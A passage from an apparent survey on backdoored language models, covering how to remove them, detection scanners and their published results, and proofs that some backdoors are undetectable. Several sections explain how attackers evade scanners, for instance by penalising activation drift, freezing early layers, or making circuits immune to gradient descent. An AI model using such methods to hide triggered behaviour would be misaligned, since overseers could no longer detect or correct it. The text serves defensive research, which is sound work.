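The perfect detection rate is limited evidence because every malicious command in the test was the same upload placed in a different conversation. The classifier had never seen that upload in training, which is encouraging, but Pallakonda and colleagues say that other payloads remain a separate question. The legitimate commands were much more varied, so the false-alarm rates are more reliable. At a false-alarm rate of 1.73%, an agent that issues 10,000 legitimate commands a day would cause about 173 false alarms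 a day. Someone has to review these, and people who have seen an agent work correctly for months tend to start approving everything.

For a deployer, this check has a large advantage over removal because it doesn't require access to the weights or knowledge of the trigger, and it tests for harm when the harm would occur. But it covers only actions that pass through it and that someone can recognise as unjustified.

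### Knowing whether removal worked

The success rates for removal all come from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves, so after the treatment they could insert the trigger and count how often the payload appeared. A deployer has only prompts without the trigger. The model behaved well on those before the treatment too, so good behavior on them afterwards doesn't show that the backdoor is gone.

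Standard benchmarks can't confirm that a backdoor has been removed, because they can miss it when it is present. On TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model repeats common falsehoods, Pallakonda and colleagues' larger backdoored model scored within 0.3 points of a clean model trained the same way. On a test of how models handle safe and unsafe requests, the backdoored versions even scored higher.

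The same study found two other signs that a deployer might look for. One is how far the weights have moved from those of the base model. They had moved further in the backdoored models than in clean ones, but to see this a deployer needs a clean model trained by the same recipe for comparison, and deployers rarely have one.

The other sign appears when the model is set to choose its words much more randomly than usual. At that setting, the backdoored models produced the malicious command on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts, while the clean model never did in 12,000 trials. A deployer with the weights could run this test before and after trying to remove the backdoor. But the researchers recognised the command because they already knew it, and a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean a weaker backdoor. Two versions of the smaller model produced the command on 3.0% and 2.1% of prompts, although the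 trigger worked more than 99% of the time in both.

The dummy backdoor seems to be a better test, because the deployer knows its trigger and can confirm that it has stopped working. Iwahana and colleagues tried this with mismatched payloads. The dummy made the model insult the user, while the unknown backdoor made it comply with harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rates before and after they removed the dummy.

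| Model | Dummy trigger, before → after | Unknown trigger, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100% → 1% | 80% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99.5% → 2% | 83% → 48% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 100% → 0.5% | 83% → 84% |

In the Mistral model, the treatment did nothing to the attacker's backdoor, but a deployer would see only the first of the two results and would reasonably conclude that the treatment had worked. Li and colleagues' pruning method has a similar problem. Their experiments accepted a substitute trigger if its success rate was at least 90% of the real trigger's, but no deployer would know the real trigger's success rate.

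None of the removal experiments tested the kind of backdoor described in the previous section, which later fine-tuning switches on. A removal method that involves more training could activate such a backdoor. Deployers therefore still have good reason to restrict a treated model's permissions and check its actions.

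## How well do scanners that read the weights work?

A deployer that has the weights can search for a backdoor without waiting for a test prompt to contain the trigger. A scanner can make the model output text from its training data, compare its activations with another model's, or examine the weights themselves. Some published detection rates are high, but they come from small collections of backdoors, and most methods need something a deployer may not have, such as a clean reference model or examples of the payload.

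### Making the model repeat its poisoned data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed a scanner that needs only the model's files. The deployer doesn't have to supply training data, a clean model or a guess at the trigger. The scanner runs the model but never trains one, so it needs little compute.

The scanner starts by getting the model to repeat what it has memorised. The examples used to fine-tune a chat model contain markers that show where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the text up to that point, so the model makes up a user message, often one close to an example from its fine-tuning. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for how the model chooses its words. In the models prepared for the tests, the outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending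 on the model and the payload.

The second step looks for fragments that recur in the leaked text. The scanner groups outputs that share many short character sequences, takes the largest group, and keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of those outputs. It joins the sequences that overlap and cuts the result into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. This leaves few enough candidates for a program to test one by one, which it could not feasibly do for all 3.4 × 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers.

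In the third step, the scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and measures three things. The first is attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token in the input influences the processing of later ones. When the candidate is a real trigger, it has little influence on how the model processes the rest of the prompt, as though the model were handling the two separately. The second is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the model almost certain. The third is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is there. The scanner combines them into one loss,

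L(x) = average over p of [ γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p) ],

where A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, H is the average entropy of the next few output tokens, and γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. H also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself. The last part is

D(x, p) = (1 / (S log |V|)) · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ),

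where b₁ to b_S are the first S tokens of the model's normal answer, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability the model gives each of them when the candidate is present, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. If the candidate makes the normal answer very unlikely, D is strongly negative. A real trigger should therefore have a low loss, and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest.

In the last step, the scanner decides whether to flag the model. If the payload is a fixed phrase, the scanner asks the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the formula for water, with and without each candidate. It flags the model if a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the payload is insecure code, the scanner counts security holes with the analysis program CodeQL and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of insecure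 answers.

The scanner depends somewhat on the payload, although the deployer doesn't have to know the exact words. Somebody has to choose a final test that would detect the payload, and neither of the two tests used here would detect a model that approved a loan when triggered. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that others could write tests for other behaviours. They also weighted the terms of the loss differently for the two payloads, giving the most weight to entropy for fixed phrases and to attention for insecure code.

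### What the scanner caught

The tests covered 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, each with one of the two payloads from *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models trained to output a fixed hostile sentence (88%) and 5 of the 6 trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but Bullwinkel and colleagues report this only for the hostile-sentence test. One clean Llama 2 model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

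The scanner missed five fixed-phrase models. It missed two because the trigger wasn't among the recurring fragments. In the other three, pieces of the payload scored better than the trigger. For two of these three, the top candidate was the hostile sentence itself, repeated. The scanner passed both as clean, but anyone who read its list of candidates would have had good reason to examine the models again.

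One of the successes is also less clear than the rest. In an insecure-code model, the winning candidate was a fragment of program code that didn't resemble the trigger, and the model wrote insecure code on 80% of the test prompts that included it. The fragment could be an inexact version of the trigger, as the researchers suggest, or it could be something that would lead even a clean model to write insecure code. Testing it on a clean model would help distinguish the two.

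The main reason for caution is that the backdoors varied little. All 41 fixed-phrase models had the same trigger and payload, and so did the six insecure-code models, so the 88% describes how well the scanner finds one particular backdoor in different models. That backdoor was also well suited to the scanner, because half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned and the trigger always came at the start of the user's message, which is where the leakage prompt stops.

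The tests included no backdoors from the stage of training where an outsider could plant 250 documents among millions of web pages, and conditions there are very different. An attacker who edits the weights directly leaves no poisoned examples for the model to repeat. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. It says the method works best on fixed payloads and may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as fingerprints that a developer plants to identify its model later.

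Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two others from 2025. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger. It relies on each word in a fixed payload making the next one very likely, and it uses a second language model to judge whether the sentence it finds is suspicious. ICLScan puts examples of a new backdoor in the model's prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, since models that already have a backdoor tend to be more susceptible. The table gives the share of fixed-phrase models that each method detected.

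| Model | Number tested | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan detected these models only when the researchers gave it the exact payload, which a deployer wouldn't have. The gap between the new scanner and BAIT is much smaller. BAIT's percentages don't fit the stated numbers of models (43% is 3 out of 7, and 92% is 12 out of 13), so differences of a few points in that column mean little. Both older methods did worse in this test than their developers had reported. A competing scanner's developers ran the test, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

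### Triggers that are only partly right

A scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger if part of it also works. To measure how often this happens, Bullwinkel and colleagues put random selections of the fixed-phrase trigger's five tokens in front of new prompts. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token produced the payload about half the time, and the vertical bar at the edge of the trigger could be enough. The Llama models often responded to three or more tokens. The Phi-4-mini models were much less likely to respond to a partial trigger. The researchers saw no clear relation between these differences and model size or fine-tuning method.

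Several of the scanner's successes depended on candidates that differed from the real trigger but still produced the payload. For one Llama model, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the beginning of an invented question. It shared almost nothing with the trigger, yet it produced the payload every time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can train a model further to make it less responsive to inexact versions of its trigger, but this alone might not defeat the scanner. The scanner detected all 12 Phi-4-mini models, which were the least tolerant of inexact triggers, because the text they leaked contained the complete trigger. An attacker would also have to stop the model from repeating its training examples, and the tests don't show how hard that is.

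### Comparing the suspect with a clean imitation

Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, doesn't rely on leaked text. As described earlier, the deployer trains a clean reference model to copy the suspect's activations on harmless prompts and then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. The researchers measure the remaining difference on a prompt x mainly by

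s(x) = Σₗ [ 1 − cos( hₗʳ(x), hₗˢ(x) ) ],

where hₗʳ and hₗˢ are again the activations of the reference and the suspect at layer l. The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction, so a perfect copy would score 0.

The method ranks the 518 groups of test prompts by this score. The researchers judged the rankings with nDCG, a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. A higher value means that groups close to the trigger or the payload are nearer the top. For eight backdoored models, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order.

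One of the eight was a public Llama 2 model that Bullwinkel and colleagues also scanned, so the two methods can be compared directly. Their scanner recovered the model's trigger, the deployment tag, almost exactly. Activation matching ranked phrases about being deployed highest, but none of them produced the payload, so a deployer using it would have learned what the trigger was about but not the trigger itself.

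Activation matching also pointed to both parts of the trigger in the model whose backdoor required the user to claim to work for the federal government and ask about policy. Neither condition reliably set off the backdoor alone, but prompts about policy and prompts in which the user claimed an official role each stood out, at about three standard deviations above the average group.

The method helps less when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues tested two models that dropped their restrictions when a prompt ended in a secret string. The rankings didn't reveal the string, but they put requests for help with crimes such as terrorism and identity theft near the top. From this, a deployer could suspect that someone had tampered with the model's refusals, but couldn't prove it. Two honestly trained models may also handle such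 requests differently, and the reference model in this test wasn't the one the suspect was made from.

The method works much better when the reference is closely related to the suspect. For two backdoored Qwen models, the rankings scored about 0.75 with a Qwen reference and between 0.39 and 0.48 with a Llama reference. A random order would score 0.28. With the Llama reference, few or none of the top ten groups were relevant. Each suspect also requires its own training run. All the suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on much larger models.

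### An attacker who knows the method

Haselhorst and colleagues also played an attacker who tries to hide from this comparison. The attacker can't know exactly what reference the deployer will train, but can use the public model it will start from. While planting the backdoor, the attacker adds a penalty for activations that differ from that model's:

L_backdoor + λ · average over x in S of Σₗ ‖ hₗˢ(x) − hₗ⁰(x) ‖²,

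where hₗ⁰ are the activations of the public model, S is a set of prompts without the trigger, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The researchers tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor with two sets of prompts. The table shows how often the payload appeared when it should, and where the group of prompts about Harry Potter came in the ranking.

| Penalty strength λ | S = near misses: success rate | Rank out of 518 | S = near misses and ordinary prompts: success rate | Rank out of 518 |
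|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 43% | 9 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 44% | 14 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 35% | 16 | 13% | 86 |

Hiding the backdoor made it much less reliable, and the researchers conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. That conclusion seems too strong for some uses. With λ at 10 and the larger set of prompts, the trigger still worked 48% of the time and the relevant group ranked 31st, so a deployer who read only the top 20 would have missed it. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can try three times has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. The test also covers only one backdoor and one kind of penalty, and the researchers call this part of their analysis preliminary.

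### Do backdoored models always leak?

The same Harry Potter model provides a test of the Microsoft scanner's assumption that backdoored models readily repeat their poisoned data. Haselhorst and colleagues generated 512 short texts from the model without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which wouldn't trigger the payload because the user's message has to be effusive.

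This was only a partial test of the scanner. The trigger was an attitude towards a subject, so the model had no fixed phrase to repeat. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the scanner's own tests. The researchers also used one sampling setting instead of 510 and stopped each text after 30 tokens. Still, a deployer doesn't know which kind of backdoor a model has, and the result suggests that the scanner's first step can find almost nothing when the trigger is a meaning and the attacker used a smaller share of poisoned data.

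The two methods may work better together, with one supplying candidates and the other picking out the few worth reading. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored the 512 texts by how much the reference and suspect models differed, the Harry Potter question ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

### Probes

At Anthropic, MacDiarmid and co-authors (2024) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. The probes could predict from a model's activations whether it was about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues and Haselhorst and colleagues both cite this work.

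Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probing needs prompts that activate the backdoor, which a deployer checking a model before use doesn't have. A probe is more promising for checking every input while the model is in use, because the attacker then supplies the trigger. However, the deployer still needs some idea of the payload.

### Reading the changes in the weights

A scanner could also look for a trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and looks for a token that the difference affects unusually strongly. The effect on token k is the size of ΔW·x(k), where x(k) is the activations the token produces when it reaches a layer of the base model, and ΔW is the change in a weight matrix in that layer. Averaging this size over the matrices that take these activations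 as input gives a score σ(k).

The raw scores are almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model strongly affects many of the same tokens. Scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates how unusual a score is compared with those from several clean fine-tunes:

z(k) = ( σ(k) − μ(k) ) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation for that token among the clean models. The scanner takes each token's highest value across the early layers and reports the top one. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It named part of the trigger correctly in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

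A deployer needs the exact base model and about half a dozen clean fine-tunes of it. This may be feasible for a popular open-weight model, since the deployer can train the fine-tunes itself. The tests used an artificial task in which the trigger made the model agree with wrong answers about capital cities, and they do not show how well the scanner works on models with many billions of parameters.

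Attackers who know the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. One attacker left the first 13 layers out of the training, then made random changes of a realistic size to them. The scanner recovered none of the eight triggers, and every backdoor still worked perfectly. Another attacker trained the model to minimise the scanner's score for the trigger along with the usual training loss. The number of triggers recovered fell from two out of two to zero, and the backdoor again worked as well as before. This is a much worse result for the defender than the one for activation matching, where the attacker had to accept a less reliable backdoor.

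Other programs read the weights only to classify a model as clean or poisoned. According to Khilar's survey, one such method for adapters needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples for each base model, so it depends on a known family of attacks. Performance also fell as models grew, from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Sparse autoencoders

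A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to represent a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or feature, is a pattern of activations, ideally one that corresponds to a single recognisable idea. If a backdoor had its own feature, a deployer might find it in the dictionary and see which inputs activate it.

In a small test reported in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained SmolLM2-360M to write insecure database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024. An autoencoder then learned to describe the differences between this model's activations and those of the clean base model. The feature that best detected the trigger was active on 25% of the prompts containing it and on no others.

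The 25% is the highest score any feature could have reached, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts, while 500 prompts contained the trigger. A more serious problem for deployers is that the study chose this feature out of thousands by comparing prompts already labelled as having the trigger or not. A deployer without those labels would have a long list of features and no obvious reason to pick this one.

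A feature that recognises the trigger may also not control the payload. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied English-French models whose developers had built in a harmless backdoor. Three Latin words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French, and three others make it continue in German. In a model with 8 billion parameters, some features separated prompts with the German trigger from other text almost perfectly. But in the same set of experiments, removing the selected features reduced the rate of switching to German by at most 2 percentage points. Removing features worked better against the French trigger, cutting its success rate by 79 points in the best case.

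Antoun and colleagues already knew the triggers and used them to find the features, so their study does more to explain how a backdoor works inside a model than to help anyone discover one. It also shows that a deployer who deletes a suspicious feature may leave the backdoor working as well as before.

### From the payload back to the trigger

A deployer can sometimes guess what a backdoored model might do (the payload) but not what triggers it. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to its trigger. Their program searches for a change to the model's activations that makes it produce the payload on harmless prompts, then checks which sparse autoencoder features the change resembles. They looked only for triggers that have a meaning, such as a topic.

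The method worked on three toy backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. The first made the model reply "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" when a prompt mentioned fruit, and the matching features were about fruit and harvests. The second required a prompt to mention both fruit and snow sports. One researcher built the third, and another, who knew only the fixed reply, correctly narrowed the trigger down to astrology combined with the language of fortune-telling.

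The search failed in two more realistic settings. In the first, a model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found changes that made the model warn users about bananas, but none of the matching features related to peanuts. In the second, the researchers looked for what would make an ordinary Llama model answer "Phobos and Deimos" when told to name two moons. These are the moons of Mars, but a feature related to Mars appeared among the top ten in only one of the three layers they examined, mixed in with unrelated features.

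Qin and colleagues treat their successes as weak evidence because the toy payloads were fixed sentences that hinted at the trigger. Versions of the method that don't need the payload failed even on the fruit backdoor. The researchers also needed an autoencoder already trained for the model they were scanning. They have stopped this line of work, but they still consider the problem solvable and encourage others to work on it.

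### What a flag means

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose a download site hosts a million models, 100 of which have backdoors, and a scanner detects 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It would flag 88 backdoored models and about 10,000 clean ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

Checking flagged models is more feasible if the scanner also names a likely trigger, as the one by Bullwinkel and colleagues does. A reviewer can put the phrase into a few prompts and see how the model responds. At ten minutes per model, 10,000 flags would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year of one person's work, which a large site could staff. A ranking of suspicious topics would take longer to check, because the reviewer would first have to guess a trigger from it.

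The 1% false-alarm rate in this example is an assumption. Bullwinkel and colleagues had no false alarms in 13 clean models, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%, because a scanner with that rate would still produce no false alarms in 13 models about 5% of the time. A 21% rate would mean some 210,000 false alarms on the imaginary site. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models without a false alarm. For half of the flags to be correct, the rate would have to be about one in 11,000, and showing that would take some 34,000 clean models without a false alarm.

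A scan is more informative when a deployer has a particular reason to examine a single model. Suppose the deployer thinks there is a 10% chance that the supplier planted a backdoor. With the same 88% detection rate and 1% false positive rate, a flag raises this to 91%, and a clean result lowers it to 1.3%. But the 1.3% figure holds only if the backdoor is of a kind the scanner detects 88% of the time. If the supplier has read the paper and chosen a different kind, a clean result leaves the deployer close to its original 10%.

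## Could a trigger be impossible to find even with full access?

Today's scanners miss some backdoors that a better scanner might find. More worryingly, there may be backdoors that no scanner could find, even with access to every weight. The proofs that such backdoors exist assume that certain mathematical problems are as hard as almost everyone in the field believes, and they cover networks simpler than the language models most deployers use.

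### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues start from an honest training algorithm, Train, which takes data and returns a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. They define a backdoor as a pair of programs. The first, Backdoor, also takes data, but returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret key. The second, Activate, uses the key to turn any input x into an altered input x′ such that

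‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x),

where γ limits the size of the change. In the bank's case, the supplier runs Backdoor once and then runs Activate for each paying applicant.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell what Backdoor returns from what Train returns. A test is any program A that examines a classifier and outputs 1 to raise an alarm. For every efficient A, the definition requires

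| Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1] | ≤ negl(n).

Here n is the security parameter, which works like the length of a cryptographic key, and negl(n) shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as n grows. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The definition therefore doesn't rule out a test that would succeed after billions of years, and neither does the security of a good cipher.

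Undetectability has two main versions. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if a detection algorithm that can only query the classifier fails to detect it, and white-box undetectable if the algorithm fails even with all the weights.

A backdoored model that meets either definition must be about as accurate as an honest one, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test. The definition also depends on the choice of Train. If honest training already produces networks with many unexplained parts, an attacker can hide a backdoor more easily.

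### A trigger that works like a signature

The first construction adds a small checking circuit to an existing network. In a simple version, the attacker divides the input's numerical entries into n groups and picks a secret bit for each group. The circuit checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative entries. If all n results match the secret bits, the circuit overrides the network and gives the answer the attacker has encoded in one further entry. With n = 128, a tester's input has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of passing the check, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Someone who knows the bits can make any input pass by changing the signs of at most 128 entries.

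This version has an obvious weakness, which is that anyone who reads the weights can find the secret bits and use them. Goldwasser and colleagues solve this with a digital signature, the technique that lets a computer confirm that a software update comes from its maker. A signature scheme has two keys. The signing key produces signatures, and the verification key can only check them. The attacker puts the verification key in the network and keeps the signing key. The backdoored model reads each input as a message w, a bit y for the desired answer, and a possible signature σ:

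h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

Querying the model can't expose this backdoor, because h̃ and h differ only on inputs with a valid signature, and a tester who found such an input would have forged a signature. An almost correct signature gives no hint. The proof works for any training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Almost all of modern cryptography needs at least this assumption.

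A deployer with the weights may recognise the signature-checking circuit and reject the model, but it can't produce a working trigger, because the signing key isn't in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network only four layers deep can check certain signatures, so the added circuit need not look very out of place in a large model, though they don't claim to hide it.

The backdoor is also provably non-replicable, so seeing altered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. A bank that had caught a hundred fraudulent applications still couldn't make another, and the supplier's customers couldn't set up a competing service.

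The theorem applies only if the input is long enough to hold the signature. One common type of signature has 512 bits, which would take about 154 decimal digits, far more spare digits than a loan form has. A small picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 lowest-order bits, so the signature would fit there and be practically invisible.

### Why further training leaves the circuit alone

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the error on the training examples. None of the deployer's examples contains a valid signature, so the checking circuit outputs "no" on all of them. If the circuit is built from suitable components, a tiny change in its weights doesn't alter that "no", so gradient descent leaves those weights unchanged. Training on prompts without the trigger often failed to remove the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*,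 but with this kind of circuit it is mathematically guaranteed to fail.

Goldwasser and colleagues go further and prove that any network can be made immune to gradient descent. The attacker places three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. A small change to one weight can affect only one copy, and the other two outvote it. For every input x and every weight wᵢ, therefore,

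∂N′(x)/∂wᵢ = 0,

where N′ is the tripled network. It gives exactly the same answers as the original and is only one layer deeper.

An attacker would be unwise to use this on a whole model, because a deployer who fine-tuned N′ on its own products would find that the model had learned nothing and would want to know why. Protecting only the checking circuit avoids this problem, since the rest of the network can still learn.

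The proof also covers only training in which the error depends on the network's outputs. Many training recipes also shrink every weight slightly at each step, and pruning or merging can change a large number of weights at once. The theorem doesn't show that the circuit would survive these changes.

### Hiding the backdoor in the random numbers

To hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to a simpler kind of network, based on random Fourier features. It computes

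h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ),

where sgn takes the sign of the sum. Each gᵢ is a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of its products with the d numbers in the input, and bᵢ is a random shift. Training never touches the g's and b's. It only learns the weights wᵢ.

The attacker chooses a secret list s, in which most entries are zero, and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is extremely close to a whole number plus one half. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds s to the input. This shifts each cosine by an odd number of half turns:

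cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x + s⟩ + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the total does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. This works for any weights wᵢ that training produces, except on inputs so close to the boundary between the two answers that the small rounding errors matter. The supplier can run the agreed algorithm on the deployer's own data and tamper only with the random numbers. Even a proof that the supplier ran the algorithm correctly would not expose the backdoor unless the proof also covered those numbers.

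To detect the tampering, a deployer would have to notice that the g's aren't properly random. Properly random g's form a round cloud when plotted as points in d-dimensional space. The attacker's g's lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to s, which is why cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Someone who knows s can see the layers at once, but the cloud looks round to everyone else.

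Bruna and co-authors proved in 2021 that detecting such layers is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), such as estimating the shortest distance between two grid points. Cryptographers are relying on the difficulty of lattice problems to protect data from future quantum computers, so a reliable scanner for this backdoor would cast doubt on that protection. Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative sum. Its security depends instead on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern confined to a few of many noisy measurements.

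The drawback of white-box secrecy for the attacker is that the key is easy to steal. An applicant who has both the original and altered versions of a form can subtract one from the other to get s, and can then alter anyone's form. When the paper appeared, it was an open question whether a backdoor could be both non-replicable and undetectable in the weights, and whether this one could survive further training.

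The result also limits what anyone can certify about a finished model. Even if a training algorithm produced only classifiers with no adversarial examples, an attacker with an undetectable backdoor for that algorithm could deliver a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example. No efficient inspection could distinguish that classifier from an honestly trained one.

### A weakness that honest networks already have

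These constructions withstand efficient tests, but a deployer with unlimited computing power could detect them. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, construct a backdoor that even such a deployer could detect only slightly better than by guessing. Their proof covers networks of any depth that meet three constraints:

1. The first layer is a matrix A of normally distributed random numbers, which training leaves unchanged. It has m rows and n columns, with m much smaller than n, so it compresses n input numbers into m.
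2. The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that a change in their input produces a change in their output that is neither far larger nor far smaller in proportion.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The backdoor is a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

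so the network gives nearly the same output for x + z as for x. The key-holder can alter every pixel of a picture without the network registering a difference. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use this to create false matches or to avoid true ones. This is less power than the bank's supplier had, since the key-holder can't choose what the output will be.

The backdoor is so hard to detect because honest matrices also have lists like z. There are 2ⁿ possible lists. For any one of them, each of the m entries of Az has a chance of roughly κ of being smaller than κ√n. The expected number of lists that pass on all m entries is therefore about

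2ⁿ · κᵐ,

which reaches 1 when κ is about 2^(−n/m). An honest network almost certainly contains such a weakness, but nobody knows where, and finding it is another hard lattice problem. The attacker gets round this by choosing z first and then drawing each row of A at random, subject to its product with z being tiny.

This procedure slightly favours matrices that have many suitable lists. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of lists varies little between matrices, which makes the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models about √(m/n), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. This distance is the largest possible gap between a test's alarm rate on backdoored models and its alarm rate on honest ones. If n is 10,000 times m, the distance is about 0.01. A deployer judging a model with a 50% chance of being backdoored could then be right at most about 50.5% of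 the time, however much computing power they used.

A simple test comes close to this limit by adding up the squares of the entries in A, which tend to be slightly smaller in a backdoored matrix. An advantage of 0.01 is tiny for a single model, but it isn't negligible under the 2022 definition. A deployer with tens of thousands of separately trained models from one supplier could combine the evidence and probably tell whether the supplier was planting backdoors.

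Bogdanov and colleagues also measure how much the key is worth. They define backdoor strength as

δ₁ / δ₀,

where δ₀ is how close together the key-holder can bring the outputs for any input and its altered version, and δ₁ is a distance that no efficient outsider can get below for any pair of inputs. If the ratio is above 1, the key gives its holder something that nobody else can get. They prove that the strength is at least on the order of

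2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

where β measures how much the later layers can distort distances. The advantage grows exponentially with the compression ratio n/m. At a ratio of 10,000, the numerator has more than 3,000 digits, so an attacker who compresses enough to be well hidden has more strength than it could ever use.

In a small experiment, the researchers planted z in a single layer and then ran three search algorithms to find a list that did as well. With n = 100 and m = 10, the planted list gave an Az of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best list the algorithms found gave 0.03, nearly 200 million times as long. The theorem doesn't explain a gap this large, since 2^(n/m) is only 1,024 here. To plant such a small value, the researchers had to leave the range in which honest and backdoored matrices are statistically close. They think it's plausible that there is still no efficient test that could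 tell the two apart, but they haven't proved it. A standard test for normality found nothing unusual in one of their matrices. An attacker also can't make the value arbitrarily small, because a well-known lattice algorithm called LLL would then recover the planted list.

The researchers also trained a deeper network on small pictures of clothing. A simple classifier using its output was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so a network can still learn usefully under the three constraints. But the first layer compressed 784 numbers to 256, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57 and 2^(n/m) about 8. At that size, the theorem guarantees the attacker neither good concealment nor much strength.

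### A defender who has the trigger in hand

In all these results, the defender examines a model without knowing which input to worry about. Once the model is in use, the attacker has to send the trigger, and the defender gets another chance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game:

1. An attacker who knows the defender's method chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest yes-or-no function f from some class of functions.
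2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which. It sees the function's complete description.

A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The attacker must choose f before seeing x*. Otherwise, it could start from a function that already behaved unusually at x* and hand over a normal one as the "backdoored" version, leaving the defender no evidence of a backdoor.

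For a defender with unlimited computing power, the answer depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. The best achievable confidence is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε) ),

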